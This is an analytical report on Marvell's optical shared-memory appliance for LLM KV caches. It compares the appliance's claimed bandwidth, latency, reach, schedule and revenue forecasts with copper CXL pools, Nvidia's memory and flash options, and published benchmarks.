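| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9 GB | 506 | 1,013 |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 0.45 GB | about 4,400 | about 8,800 |

With DeepSeek-V3, all 300 conversations would fit in the server's own memory, so the appliance would make no difference in Marvell's test. The extra capacity would become useful only with longer conversations or many more of them. LLaMA 405B is a favorable example for the appliance because its cache is large and very slow to recompute.

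### "64×" more conversations, and 370 times faster

Ding and colleagues conclude that one server with the appliance can serve "64×" more concurrent conversations than a server with 2 TB of memory, but their own figures don't support this. The appliance has 16 times the server's memory, or 17 times counting the server's own 2 TB. If sixteen servers share the appliance equally, the increase is twofold. The number 64 would be right for a server with 512 GB, the amount in their A100 test machine, so it may be left over from an earlier comparison.

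"Concurrent" can also mislead, because the appliance would let the server keep many more conversations open while users read or type, but not answer many more at once. A conversation's cache has to be in HBM while the model is generating a reply, and the eight H200s have room for only about 11 full-length conversations.

According to Marvell, an earlier paper by Ding and Diep reports a more plausible 16 times as many concurrent users for LLaMA 405B, and a time to first token that is 100 times shorter with 100,000 tokens and 370 times shorter with a million. The paper won the best paper award in March 2026 at HCDS's *5th Workshop on Heterogeneous Composable and Disaggregated Systems*, which covers shared and reconfigurable computer hardware. The workshop asked for papers of four to six pages and hid the authors' names from reviewers.

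The factor of 16 is the ratio of 32 TB to 2 TB, and it applies only if one server has the whole pool. The 100-fold improvement matches the best result of the GPU benchmark, which didn't involve the appliance.

The 370-fold figure is probably a projection. Meta designed LLaMA 3.1 405B for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that an input of that length needs a 66.1 GB cache, so a million tokens would need 516 GB. With the weights loaded at two bytes per parameter, as in the benchmark, eight H200s have only about 320 GB left and couldn't have held the cache.

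Marvell's claimed gain is reasonable as a projection. By the benchmark's formula, each token takes about four times as much computation to process in a million-token input as in one of 100,000 tokens, while its cache takes no longer to load. The 100-fold gain would therefore grow to about 400-fold, close to Marvell's number. Recomputing a million-token cache on eight H200s would take roughly 20 minutes, while the appliance could deliver it in about 4 seconds over a PCIe 6 connection. To fit the cache, the server would still need more HBM, a compressed cache or a smaller version of the model.

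## Results from working systems that do not use optical memory

Several research teams have connected real servers to shared memory over copper and measured how much it helps a language model. Their tests are the best physical evidence for the idea behind the appliance, because they include the delays in processors, GPUs and software that Marvell's emulation and simulations left out. They also strengthen the case for competing products, since a buyer may be able to get a shared pool without optics.

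### Beluga at Alibaba

Beluga, the pool Marvell used as its latency baseline, has 8 TB of DDR5 behind an XConn switch box. The box contains two switch chips and can connect up to 16 servers. Each server has two CXL adapters, one per processor, in place of the four network cards that would normally link it to a pool.

Most existing pools use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another server's memory without involving that server's processor. In the common version, software first copies the KV cache from the GPU into a buffer in the server's own memory, and the card sends it from there. The cache is also scattered across the GPU's memory. For the Qwen-32B model that Yang and colleagues tested, a block of 16 tokens consists of 128 pieces of about 20 KB, but the network card accepts only 30 pieces per request, so software must split each block across several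 requests. Beluga's GPUs can address the pool as memory, so one small GPU program can gather all 128 pieces and write them directly to the pool.

The tests used two servers with eight Nvidia H20 GPUs each, so nobody has published results for all sixteen servers. Every GPU ran its own copy of the model, and the engineers limited each pool to 2 TB. They sent prompts of more than 15,000 tokens as fast as the servers could handle them, then sent the same prompts again. The servers found 30% of the input in a cache during the first run, and the pool already held all of it for the second. The main comparison was with Mooncake, open-source software that pools the memory of many servers over an RDMA network.

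| | vLLM alone | Dynamo | Mooncake | Beluga |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, mean time to first token | 18.8 s | 18.0 s | 19.7 s | 17.2 s |
| First run, requests per second | 0.96 | 1.15 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| Second run, mean time to first token | 18.2 s | 15.7 s | 13.0 s | 1.4 s |
| Second run, requests per second | 0.96 | 1.32 | 1.54 | 11.32 |

Beluga's widely quoted results, an 89.6% shorter time to first token and 7.35 times the throughput, are relative to Mooncake in the second run. In the first run, Beluga shortened time to first token by 12.4% and raised throughput by 21.5%. Dynamo did better than Mooncake in that run, and Beluga handled only 8% more requests than Dynamo.

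Reuse in production services falls between the levels in the two runs, at 50 to 90% according to Kiyawat and Skadron's *Reimagining LLM Inference Infrastructure with Memory-Centric KV Cache Servers*. A rough interpolation between the runs gives Beluga about 1.5 times Mooncake's throughput at 50% reuse and 3.6 times at 90%.

Much of the gap in the second run probably came from Mooncake's software. At the block size given in the paper, a 15,000-token prompt has a cache of about 2.4 GB. Mooncake served 1.54 such prompts a second, so each server loaded roughly 2 GB/s, about 1% of its network cards' capacity. When Yang and colleagues timed transfers of individual cache blocks, Beluga was only 39% faster at reading and 36% faster at writing. They acknowledge that Mooncake made extra memory copies that its developers were working to remove.

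Mooncake has since improved. *Serving Agentic Workloads at Scale with vLLM x Mooncake* (Qiao, Le and colleagues) reports 3.8 times the throughput and a 46-fold shorter time to first token on requests from AI agents, with nearly linear scaling to 60 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. The baseline appears to be vLLM recomputing shared text, so the result doesn't rank Mooncake against Beluga. But in the Beluga test, Mooncake raised vLLM's throughput by only 60% even with everything cached. Repeating that test with current software might well show a much smaller advantage for CXL.

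### Problems that the appliance could share

A processor could read Beluga's memory pool at 46 GB/s through one adapter, but a GPU reached only 26 GB/s, less than half the adapter's rated 64 GB/s. Yang and colleagues traced the loss to the processor's root complex. They found almost the same limit when a GPU exchanged data with an ordinary network card, without CXL memory.

Data from Marvell's appliance would take the same route. If a PCIe 6 server lost the same share of its bandwidth, the card's 128 GB/s would fall to about 52 GB/s, and a 3.3 GB cache would take 63 milliseconds to load instead of 26. Newer processors may lose less. Yang and colleagues got twice the bandwidth by using two pairs of GPUs and network cards, but that result doesn't show what happens when eight GPUs share one card, as in Marvell's design.

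Ding and colleagues' rendezvous method assumes that a KV cache has reached the pool once the GPU reports that its transfer is complete. On Beluga's Intel servers, this isn't true by default, because the Data Direct I/O feature places data arriving from a GPU in the processor's own cache. Another server could then read old data from the pool. Alibaba's engineers solved the problem by switching the feature off and marking the pool as uncacheable. Marvell's customers could do the same, but the published description of the appliance doesn't mention it.

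Spreading data over all 32 of Beluga's memory devices raised throughput by a third compared with filling them one after another. This supports Marvell's decision to interleave transfers across sixteen modules.

### TraCT and the value of a single copy

TraCT, built by researchers at Virginia Tech and the memory maker SK hynix, uses shared memory to pass KV caches from a prefill server to a decode server. In competing network-based systems, the prefill server may keep old caches in its own memory, but it must still send the decode server the whole cache for every request. With TraCT, the prefill server writes only the new part to the shared memory, and the decode server reads the old and new parts from there.

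Yoon, Min and colleagues (2025) report in *TraCT* that this cut the mean time to first token by up to 9.8 times and raised peak throughput by up to 1.6 times. Their system had only two servers with one Nvidia A6000 workstation GPU each, an 8B model, and 64 GB of shared memory that delivered 10.1 GB/s with a latency of 640 ns. The comparison systems used a 100 Gbps network, and the researchers turned off caching in the GPUs' own memory.

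The 9.8-fold result also comes from artificial requests sent to overloaded servers. The paper's waiting-time charts run to 250 seconds. When requests arrive faster than a server can answer them, the queue keeps growing, so the measured ratio depends partly on how long the test lasts.

In a later test, described in *Disaggregated LLM Serving with CXL Shared Memory KV Cache at Rack-Scale*, Yoon (2026) replayed 500 real multi-turn conversations on the same kind of hardware, with twice as much shared memory, and found smaller gains. The mean time to first token fell by a factor of up to 2.6. All the systems completed about the same number of requests per second, but TraCT completed up to 1.9 times as many within the target of 0.4 seconds for the first token and 0.1 seconds for each later one.

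These gains came from reusing cached data, not from a faster link. In the chats, 63% of the input was already in the shared cache, so TraCT had to write less than half as much data as its rivals sent. With reuse turned off, TraCT was somewhat slower than the network, which could carry 12.5 GB/s, although the 2025 paper had found TraCT faster. A pool saves that work whether copper or fibre connects it, so these results are good evidence for shared memory but not for optics.

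Coordinating the servers was a serious problem because the memory device had no built-in way for one server to lock a shared record. In Yoon's first design, a server sometimes waited more than 750 microseconds for a lock when 64 were in use. A better design kept the wait well under 100 microseconds. The hardware locks in Marvell's modules could avoid much of this overhead if they work as described.

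### Copper products from Penguin and Marvell

Copper-based memory products are further along than the appliance. Penguin Solutions (2026) announced a KV cache server in March and said that customers were already deploying it. It contains 3 TB of ordinary DDR5 and up to eight CXL cards of 1 TB each. Penguin advertises this as 11 TB of "CXL-based memory", although only 8 TB is on CXL cards. The server works with Dynamo, and Penguin claims it is ten times as fast as SSDs, but the announcement doesn't include latency or bandwidth per connected server. Penguin is also building the first optical appliance, so it can sell customers either kind of pool.

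Marvell sells its copper products under the name Structera. According to Futurum, Marvell says it is shipping its Structera X memory expanders to large cloud companies. One version accepts older DDR4 sticks, which lets an operator reuse memory from retired servers. Marvell reports up to 4.8 times the inference throughput and an 82.7% shorter time to first token with Structera in pooled configurations. It does not name a customer that has reproduced these results.

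The closest rival to the appliance is Marvell's 48 TB switch, the Structera S 30260. Futurum lists its total bandwidth as 4 TB/s and its round trip as under 460 ns. Split evenly among 16 servers, that bandwidth would be 250 GB/s each, but the real figure could be much lower. The 2 TB/s advertised for XConn's older switch chip includes both directions of traffic on the connections to servers and memory, so servers can read from the pool at a combined 512 GB/s. If Marvell counts the same way, each of 16 servers would get about 64 GB/s, half the bandwidth claimed for the optical network card.

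Marvell's engineers show the weaknesses of copper using a switch from XConn, a company that Marvell now also owns (Jang, Song and colleagues, 2026, *A CXL Memory Rack for Multi-Turn LLM Serving*).

### Reach, delay and power

Copper's short reach is Marvell's strongest argument against it. Yang and colleagues recommend CXL for memory pools within a single rack, where copper links of a few metres are long enough. Nvidia's eight-GPU H200 server is eight rack units high, so a standard 42-unit rack holds at most five, and sixteen need at least four racks. Many data centers put fewer in each rack because of the servers' power and cooling needs. An operator could give each rack its own copper-linked pool, but servers in different racks then couldn't share caches or use each other's spare memory.

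Marvell (2026) divides its product range in the same way. Its August announcement presents CXL for expanding and pooling memory within a rack, and Photonic Fabric for sharing memory between racks.

Lower delay is a weaker argument for the appliance. Its 350 ns delay is about 24% lower than the Structera switch's 460 ns, but 11 metres of fibre would add enough delay to cancel the difference. Neither figure comes from a test of a finished product, and the two may not cover the same path.

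A shorter delay barely speeds up loading a whole KV cache. It should matter more if a GPU reads from the pool while generating an answer, which is impractical with standard attention. Some newer models use sparse attention instead. For each new token, a small scoring step selects the most relevant earlier tokens, and the model reads only the cache entries for those tokens.

In *SAC*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this on a server with eight H20 GPUs and a 2 TB memory pool behind an XConn switch. For each new token, the model they ran, DeepSeek-V3.2, selects 2,048 earlier tokens in each layer. In a conversation of 128,000 tokens, the cache entries for those tokens total about 144 MB, less than 2% of the cache. The GPUs fetched these entries from the pool as they needed them. With a network-based pool, the server had to copy the entire cache first. Compared with that setup, throughput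 was 2.1 times as high and the time to first token was 9.7 times shorter.

Throughput was also within 9% of what the server achieved with the cache in its own memory, so a link as good as local memory could have raised throughput by only about 10% in this test. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 61 layers, so saving 500 ns per layer would save about 30 microseconds per token, which is negligible when a token usually takes tens of milliseconds.

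Ding and colleagues argue that the power consumption of electrical switches grows faster than their number of ports. This is plausible, but they didn't measure the power consumption of a memory pool connected by copper. A fair comparison would also have to include the power used by the lasers and the sixteen optical network cards, each of which contains a version of the module's chip.

### Nvidia's larger memories

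GPUs now on sale have much more memory than those in Marvell's tests. Each of the 72 GPUs in the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that Nvidia says is in full production, has 288 GB of HBM with a bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s, which is twice the capacity and four times the bandwidth of an H200. The rack holds 20.7 TB of HBM, nearly two thirds of the appliance's DDR5 capacity.

It also has up to 54 TB of ordinary memory, attached to 36 CPUs. Each CPU shares a package with two GPUs and connects to them through NVLink-C2C, a short, fast version of Nvidia's link between chips. Nvidia rates this connection at 1.8 TB/s, probably counting both directions. If so, each GPU could read at up to 450 GB/s.

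| | Marvell's appliance with 16 eight-GPU servers | Processor memory in a Vera Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity per GPU | 250 GB | 750 GB |
| Bandwidth per GPU, all loading at once | 16 GB/s | up to 450 GB/s |

For a service running on one of these racks, the appliance would be a small and slow addition to the existing memory. It could still help racks share caches, but the card needs a suitable slot, and Futurum notes that Nvidia's rack designs leave little room for other companies' memory. Older H100 and H200 servers have less memory and would benefit more, but their PCIe 5 connections could use only half of the card's bandwidth. The optical chiplet may therefore have better prospects in custom XPUs, whose designers can make room for it.

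Nvidia's network connections have also become faster. Each GPU in a Vera Rubin rack has about 225 GB/s of network bandwidth in each direction, more than Marvell's card provides for a whole server. A network transfer takes microseconds longer to start than a CXL read, but this adds little to the time needed to move a cache of several gigabytes. A memory pool built on an ordinary network could now exceed 100 GB/s, the target Ding and colleagues set for a new kind of memory.

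### Nvidia's flash storage for KV caches

Nvidia is promoting flash for KV caches that don't fit in memory. Its Dynamo software divides cache storage into numbered tiers, as Jang and colleagues explain. G1 is the GPU's HBM, G2 is the server's own memory, G3 is its SSDs, and G4 is shared storage on the network. Dynamo moves cache blocks between these tiers. Nvidia has now added the CMX platform, which NAND Research places at "G3.5", between a server's own SSDs and general network storage. Marvell's appliance would fit between G2 and G3.

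CMX keeps caches on SSDs that several racks can share. A BlueField-4, Nvidia's processor for network and storage traffic, manages the drives. When Dynamo selects a cache for reuse, another BlueField-4 in the GPU's server requests it, and the data travels over Ethernet using RDMA. The system can skip some ordinary storage safeguards, since a server can always recompute a lost cache. In its overview of CMX, Nvidia claims up to five times as many tokens per second and five times the power efficiency of traditional storage, but gives no figures for capacity, bandwidth or latency. The comparison leaves out pools built from memory, so it doesn't indicate whether CMX would outperform Marvell's appliance.

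Jang and colleagues, who work mainly at SK hynix, provide better evidence that flash can be fast enough. Their prototype combines SSDs with a little memory behind a CXL interface. A server can identify which cache blocks a conversation will need as soon as the user's message arrives, so the device can copy them from flash to memory before the GPU requests them. The prototype performed about 30% worse than a Mooncake pool with 1 TB of memory, but used one sixteenth as much memory. An operator who can accept that loss may not need a pool made entirely of DDR5.

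Their measurements also suggest that the HBM in Marvell's modules may need help from software, such as prefetching, to be useful. In multi-turn chats, a server read most cache blocks once per turn and rarely needed them again soon. A small, fast memory that only keeps recently used data works poorly with this pattern, so SK hynix had to add prefetching to make its device's internal memory useful.

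At the trade show where it promoted the optical modules, Marvell also announced the Bravera SC6, an SSD controller designed to let customers move more of the KV cache from HBM to SSDs. This is hard to reconcile with Marvell's statement that SSDs are unsuitable for active inference.

Nvidia is both a competitor and a partner of Marvell. Its large processor memories and CMX could make the appliance unnecessary, and Marvell helps cloud companies design XPUs that replace Nvidia's GPUs. Yet in March, Marvell (2026) announced that Nvidia had invested $2 billion in it and that the two would work together on silicon photonics. Marvell will also make XPUs and network chips that connect to NVLink. Tom's Hardware's *Why Nvidia just poured $2 billion into AI ASIC competitor Marvell* describes the deal as a soft form of lock-in, because it ties even rival chips to Nvidia's technology. Marvell has not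 said in the announcement or its later publicity that Nvidia will support the appliance, but Marvell's planned plug-in for Dynamo wouldn't require Nvidia to change its software.

### Models and methods that need less memory

An operator can also make the caches smaller. The simplest method is quantization, which stores each key and value with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the cache to a little over a quarter of its size, since the server must also store scaling factors. However, the rounding can make answers worse. Another method deletes the keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant, but a later question may depend on them. Lossless compression avoids both risks, but standard programs such as LZ4 save little or nothing on a KV cache in its usual layout.

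Changes to the model itself can save more. DeepSeek-V3.2 combines the compressed keys and values of earlier DeepSeek models with sparse attention. Ma and colleagues report that it needs 9.2 GB of cache for a request with 128,000 tokens of context. LLaMA 405B would need about 68 GB for the same request. Two terabytes of server memory could therefore hold about 217 of these requests with DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 30 with LLaMA 405B.

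The researchers also found that the model read only 21% of the entries in this cache while writing 1,000-token answers to requests of that length. The server can't delete the other 79%, because the entries needed for later tokens aren't known in advance. Sparse attention therefore reduces how much data has to move, but not how much a service has to store.

Sparse attention could work in Marvell's favor. A GPU that gets only 16 GB/s from the appliance could fetch the 144 MB for a new token in about 9 milliseconds, or less if it kept recently used entries in HBM. The server would no longer need to copy a whole cache into HBM before continuing a conversation, which would leave room there to serve more users at once. However, smaller caches also let a server fit more of them in its own memory, and a copper pool has already supplied sparse reads quickly enough.

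### Other suppliers of optical links

Other companies also want to connect chips with light. The American start-up Ayar Labs makes an optical chiplet that fits in the same package as a processor, and in 2025 it announced a version with 8 Tbps of bandwidth. Lightmatter, another American company, makes a photonic interposer that sits under several chips, and it announced one with 114 Tbps the same year. Either technology could connect an XPU to memory in another box, but the customer would still need a memory device with its own controller and optical link. Marvell has the advantage of developing the memory module and the link together.

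### How the options compare

The table gives read bandwidth in one direction. The figures for the server's own memory describe the H200 machines in Marvell's tests, except for the latency, which is a typical value from Jang and colleagues.

| Option | Capacity | Bandwidth | Latency | Reach | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server's own DDR5 | 2 TB | 165 GB/s per server | 80 to 140 ns | inside the server | running hardware |
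| Beluga | 8 TB for up to 16 servers | 26 GB/s to a GPU through one adapter | 750 to 900 ns | one rack | running hardware, two servers tested |
| TraCT | 128 GB for two servers | 10 GB/s | 640 ns | not given | running hardware |
| Penguin's KV cache server | 11 TB | not given | not given | not given | maker's specifications; customers deploying |
| Marvell's Structera switch | 48 TB for 16 or 32 servers | about 64 to 250 GB/s per server, with 16 | under 460 ns | a few metres | maker's specifications |
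| Processor memory in Vera Rubin | 54 TB per rack | up to 450 GB/s per GPU | not given | one rack | maker's specifications; in production |
| Nvidia CMX | not given | not given | not given | several racks | maker's claims |
| Marvell's memory appliance | 32 TB for up to 16 servers | 128 GB/s per server | 350 ns, plus 10 ns per metre | 30 to over 100 metres | design figures, emulation and simulation |

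## What has been announced, demonstrated and scheduled

As of early December 2026, customers can't buy the memory appliance, and none has reported testing one. Marvell plans to give customers samples of the module in 2027, and Penguin Solutions plans to offer samples of a finished appliance in the second half of that year. Samples are early units that a few customers evaluate before anyone places a large order, so data centers are unlikely to install many appliances before 2028. Celestial AI had expected to be much further along by now.

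### The 2025 plan and the sale to Marvell

When Celestial AI presented the module in 2025, it was a start-up that had raised close to $600 million since 2020, according to Gazettabyte. It aimed its technology at eight potential customers: four large cloud companies and four chipmakers. The 2025 module had 2 TB of DDR5 and between 48 and 72 GB of HBM. Penguin was already building the box for sixteen of these modules then, before it announced its agreement with Marvell in November 2026.

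On 2 December 2025, Marvell agreed to buy the start-up for about $3.25 billion, in the form of $1 billion in cash and 27.2 million Marvell shares. The sellers can receive up to 27.2 million more shares, worth $2.25 billion at the deal's share price, if the business meets sales targets by the end of January 2029. They get a third of the extra shares if total sales reach $500 million and all of them if sales exceed $2 billion. Marvell completed the purchase on 2 February 2026 (Marvell, 2026).

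Marvell said the first use of the technology would be optical links between XPUs, so memory was not the main reason for the deal. The company mentioned pooled memory appliances only as one of several applications that might follow "over time". Dave Brown, an Amazon executive, endorsed the purchase in the same announcement, but his statement was about optical interconnects and didn't mention memory. According to Gazettabyte, the research firm LightCounting identified Amazon as Marvell's lead customer.

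In March 2026, Marvell still described the technology in much the same way. In a product list for an optics conference, it presented Photonic Fabric as a way to link XPUs across several racks and recommended its copper-based CXL products for expanding memory.

### From a 2026 launch to samples in 2027

Marvell gave the memory module more attention at FMS, the Future of Memory and Storage show in Santa Clara, California. On 4 August it announced the module there, together with the optical network card and the optical chiplet, as parts of a system for sharing up to 32 TB of memory between racks. The company claimed the system would let a data center produce up to two to three times as many tokens in the same space and with the same power, but it didn't describe a test that supported this. The announcement's availability section gave a sampling date for Marvell's new SSD controller but none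 for any of the optical products.

Marvell next presented the module at its investor day on 6 October, according to EconoTimes' *Marvell Controller to Equip Penguin CXL Card for Reused Server DDR4* (2026). This was probably the showing that Amir reported later that month. Marvell said several customers would receive samples in 2027 but didn't name them.

On 16 November, Marvell and Penguin announced that they were designing a server system together. It will combine Marvell's modules and network cards with Penguin's memory appliances and computing servers. EconoTimes reports that samples should follow in the second half of 2027. Penguin introduced its own photonic appliance at the same time, with samples expected in the same period.

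A comparison with the plans that Gazettabyte reported around the time of the takeover shows the delay:

| Product | Date expected in late 2025 | Date expected in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples of the memory module | first half of 2026 | 2027 |
| Samples of the optical network card | first half of 2026 | second half of 2027, as part of the joint server |
| Penguin's appliance | 2026 | second half of 2027, samples only |

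Both the module and the appliance are at least six months late, and possibly well over a year. Marvell hasn't publicly explained the delay. The takeover may have slowed the work, or Marvell may have changed the design as its attention moved from directly connected XPUs to servers with network cards. A few customers may also have received early modules privately, although Marvell would then have had little reason to describe its first samples as a plan for 2027.

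The 2026 paper by Ding and colleagues fits the later schedule. In July, the engineers expected appliance hardware later in the year and had not yet run end-to-end tests on it. If the hardware arrived on time, Marvell would have at least a few months to find faults before customers received samples. Neither company has announced that the hardware has arrived.

### What exists as hardware

Nobody has publicly reported a working module that serves data to real GPUs. There is no public date for the first working module chip, so it is hard to tell how close Marvell is to a demonstration.

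The optical link is further along, since engineers have already tested physical transceivers. A good transceiver removes one large risk, but the module's memory controllers and switch also have to work, simultaneously and directly above the optics.

Virk told Gazettabyte in 2025 that "Nobody's ever built anything like this", referring to a chip with its optical connections in the middle. This could mean that Celestial AI had already built one, but Gazettabyte wrote only that the company had "detailed" the module. Marvell's engineers later used an emulator to measure the chip's speed. They would probably have timed a real module if they had had one that worked well enough, but this isn't proof, because an emulator is also useful for checking a design after the first chips arrive.

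The events of 2026 don't establish whether a memory module has worked. Marvell (2026) said before FMS that it would showcase its memory and storage products there, which could mean anything from a poster to a running system. Photonic Fabric won the show's AI Infrastructure award, but Marvell says the award was for the optical technology in general, including links within a chip package and between servers, so it isn't evidence that a memory module worked. In November, EconoTimes still called the module a "proposed design".

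Coverage of Penguin's appliance is less clear about whether it exists yet. Virk and Mills discussed it that month at SC26, a supercomputing conference, and Anthony wrote afterwards that each appliance "holds" 16 TB, which implies a finished product. EconoTimes described it that week as a planned unit. ServerNews published pictures supplied by Penguin, but these don't establish that a working product exists, because they could be renderings or show an empty case.

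Marvell could answer the most basic doubts with a fairly simple demonstration, by connecting one server to one module, loading a KV cache into a GPU and publishing how long the load took. That time would include delays in the server and its software, which the emulation left out. To show that servers can share the appliance, Marvell would need at least two, one writing a cache and the other reading it.

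### Penguin's 16 TB appliance

The published figures for Penguin's product, the MemoryAI Photonic Appliance, match eight modules, half the number in Marvell's headline version:

| | One module | Eight modules | Penguin's appliance | Sixteen modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 | 2 TB | 16 TB | 16 TB | 32 TB |
| HBM3E | 72 GB | 576 GB | 576 GB | 1,152 GB |
| Optical bandwidth | 7.2 Tbps | 57.6 Tbps | 57.6 Tbps | 115.2 Tbps |

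Penguin may want to offer a larger version later. Space is one practical reason to start with eight modules, since sixteen need 128 memory sticks in a single box.

The smaller size affects capacity more than speed. With LLaMA 405B, 16 TB would hold about 310 caches of 100,000 tokens each, instead of 620. The number of ports isn't public. If Penguin kept all sixteen, an even split would give each server 1 TB, half of what the servers in Marvell's tests could hold in their own memory. With eight ports, each server would get 2 TB.

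Servers with network cards would probably lose no bandwidth, because the card can pass on only 128 GB/s. Eight modules could together send one server about 205 GB/s, based on the 25.6 GB/s that Ding and colleagues measured for each link in emulation. The maximum for an XPU with an optical chiplet would fall from about 410 GB/s to 205 GB/s. Penguin could avoid this by giving each port two links to every module, but the appliance would then have room for only eight ports.

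Penguin calls the appliance "HBM-class" in the title of its press release. That is generous, since nearly all of the memory is DDR5 and a whole server would receive data through its card at less than 3% of the speed at which a single H200 reads its own HBM. Anthony's description of the product as 16 TB "of HBM and DDR5 memory" could also give the impression that much of the memory is HBM.

According to ServerNews, software could use the appliance's HBM as a cache or address it directly, and an operator could either give each workload a fixed amount of memory or adjust the amounts as demand changes. ServerNews also reports that processors would connect through Marvell's network cards using CXL 3.0. This suggests the card may be faster than Mahatme's 2025 slides indicated, since they listed only the slower CXL 2.0.

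But ServerNews also points out that Penguin has not yet given the information a buyer would need most: the sustained bandwidth for each accelerator, the delay when many accelerators use the memory at once, and which accelerators the appliance will support. Penguin may not know the bandwidth and delay until it has hardware to test.

Marvell and Penguin say they are designing their joint server for memory pools on the scale of a petabyte, or 1,000 TB. That would take about 63 of Penguin's appliances, with around 500 modules. It is unclear how one server would reach all the modules, because the published design connects each port only to those inside a single appliance, and a server could have several network cards but not dozens. Connecting the appliances through more chips would add delay, and dividing the petabyte into separate pools would limit which servers could share a cache.

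### 30, 50 or 100 metres

The companies and their engineers have given several different figures for how far the memory can be from the servers:

| Stated distance | Source |
|---|---|
| A few metres | ServerNews, on Penguin's appliance |
| Tens of metres | Anthony, after the interview with Marvell and Penguin |
| Up to 30 metres | Marvell's blog post about the technology |
| Up to 50 metres | Marvell's August announcement |
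| More than 100 metres | Ding and colleagues' 2026 paper |

These figures don't necessarily conflict. The paper gives the range of the optical signal, while Marvell's blog post refers to the distance between racks. Installers usually route fibre up to an overhead tray and down again, so racks 30 metres apart might need 40 or 50 metres of fibre. Marvell may also have chosen a lower limit for the product to leave a margin for weak connections or to keep the delay down.

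The safest of Marvell's figures for planning is 30 metres. That would cover several rows of racks in many data centers, whereas copper reaches only a few metres. None of the distances comes from a published test of a complete module, and customers will get their first chance to check them with Penguin's samples.

### Sales forecasts and the share from memory

Marvell expects the former Celestial AI business to reach annual sales of $500 million by the end of its 2028 fiscal year and $1 billion a year later. Both figures are annualized rates, meaning that Marvell takes the sales of one quarter and multiplies them by four. Marvell's fiscal years also run well ahead of the calendar. The third quarter of fiscal 2027 ended on 31 October 2026, as 金融界's *迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)Q3营收超31亿美元创历史新高 数据中心业务收入同比大增75%* (2026) reports, so the forecasts translate as follows:

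| Forecast | Fiscal period | Calendar period | Sales in one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sales | second half of fiscal 2028 | August 2027 to January 2028 | not given |
| $500 million a year | fourth quarter of fiscal 2028 | November 2027 to January 2028 | $125 million |
| $1 billion a year | fourth quarter of fiscal 2029 | November 2028 to January 2029 | $250 million |

Marvell expects sales of $125 million a quarter but doesn't say how much should come from memory and how much from links between XPUs. The schedule suggests that memory will contribute almost nothing at first, because Penguin's appliance will only be reaching its first test customers when Marvell expects sales to reach that level, and sample units don't bring in that much revenue. Celestial AI's plan for links between XPUs was much further advanced. Gazettabyte reported that the company expected to deliver a first product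 to a large cloud company in early 2026 and begin volume shipments in early 2027. Celestial AI's first revenue, in 2025, came from three chiplet designs.

Memory could play a larger part in the $1 billion forecast, since customers would have had about a year to evaluate the appliance by then. But Marvell first published that forecast in December 2025, when Celestial AI still expected to ship samples of its memory modules within months, and repeated it when it completed the purchase in February. Any memory sales included in the forecast may now arrive later, though sales of links between XPUs could make up the difference.

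If sales rise steadily between Marvell's two forecasts, they will total a little under $1 billion by the end of January 2029. Under the terms of the takeover, that would earn the sellers a third of the extra shares, but it is less than half of what they need for the full amount. Even if sales jumped to $250 million a quarter as early as February 2028, the total would be only about $1.2 billion. The often quoted maximum price of $5.5 billion would therefore be reached only if the business did far better than Marvell has forecast. LightCounting is more cautious still and thinks Marvell is unlikely to earn back its investment before 2030, according to Gazettabyte.

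In March 2026, Marvell told investors that Celestial AI and XConn, its newly acquired maker of CXL switches, would together bring in about $250 million in fiscal 2028, according to a summary of the *Marvell Technology, Inc. Q4 FY2026 Earnings Call*. This is consistent with the earlier forecast, in which Celestial AI alone would bring in $125 million in the final quarter. The other $125 million would come from Celestial AI's sales earlier in the year and a full year of XConn's sales. The $250 million would be less than 2% of the roughly $15 billion that Marvell then expected to bring in that year.

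In its latest results, published on 1 December 2026, Marvell reported quarterly revenue of $3.155 billion, up 52% from a year earlier. Data center revenue rose 75%, and the company raised its forecast for fiscal 2028 again. These figures don't separate Photonic Fabric from Marvell's other data center products, so the higher forecast doesn't show that the memory module is selling or on schedule. At $125 million a quarter, the whole Celestial AI business would equal about 4% of Marvell's current revenue. Celestial AI's sales may also become harder to track because Marvell is buying Lumentum, a much larger maker of optical components. TechPowerUp's *Marvell Technology Reports Q3 2027 Financial Results* included the company's update on that purchase, which ServerNews valued at $115 billion.

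## Whether it would reduce data center spending

Marvell argues that its shared memory would lower spending because operators now buy GPUs partly for the HBM attached to them, and so pay for computing power they may not use. The description of such a GPU as "the world's most expensive memory controller" comes from Lazovsky, then head of Celestial AI, in The Next Platform's *Celestial AI Wants To Break The Memory Wall, Fuse HBM With DDR5* (2024). In its blog post, Marvell adds that keeping KV caches in HBM is prohibitively expensive and that GPUs lose time waiting for data. The company argues that a shared pool would let operators buy memory without processors and get more tokens from the GPUs they already own.

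Amir relayed the claim that the module would "slash" capital spending, but Marvell hasn't said by how much. In its August announcement, Marvell promised a lower total cost of ownership only for its copper-based Structera X products. It promised that the optical system would produce more tokens from the same building and power supply, which an operator could achieve without spending less. Ding and colleagues leave a cost-benefit analysis, including a comparison with "simply provisioning additional servers", to future work. Neither Marvell nor Penguin has announced a price for the appliance.

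### The claim of two to three times as many tokens

Marvell has explained this claim in two ways. In August it said that servers would load KV caches from shared memory instead of storage. In a Marvell video, Mahatme promised "2–3× more compute" for the same power, from using less energy to move data and making better use of GPUs. Marvell gave no measurement with either explanation.

Energy savings can't account for the whole gain. Virk told Chen and Chen that data centers spend more than half their energy on moving data, and that reducing this would let them produce roughly twice as many tokens. If the share is exactly half and optical links need a quarter of the energy, as Marvell claims, the energy per token falls by 37.5%, so the same power supply could produce 1.6 times as many tokens. Even if moving data used no energy, output would only double.

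Lazovsky's own estimate is lower. According to 张, Lazovsky expects Marvell's more efficient optical links to cut a data center's total energy use by more than 25% once they are fully deployed. A 25% cut would allow about 1.3 times as many tokens from the same energy. To reach two or three times, the GPUs would also have to become 1.5 to 2.25 times as productive. Lazovsky's estimate is for links between XPUs, so an operator that bought only memory appliances and network cards wouldn't get this saving.

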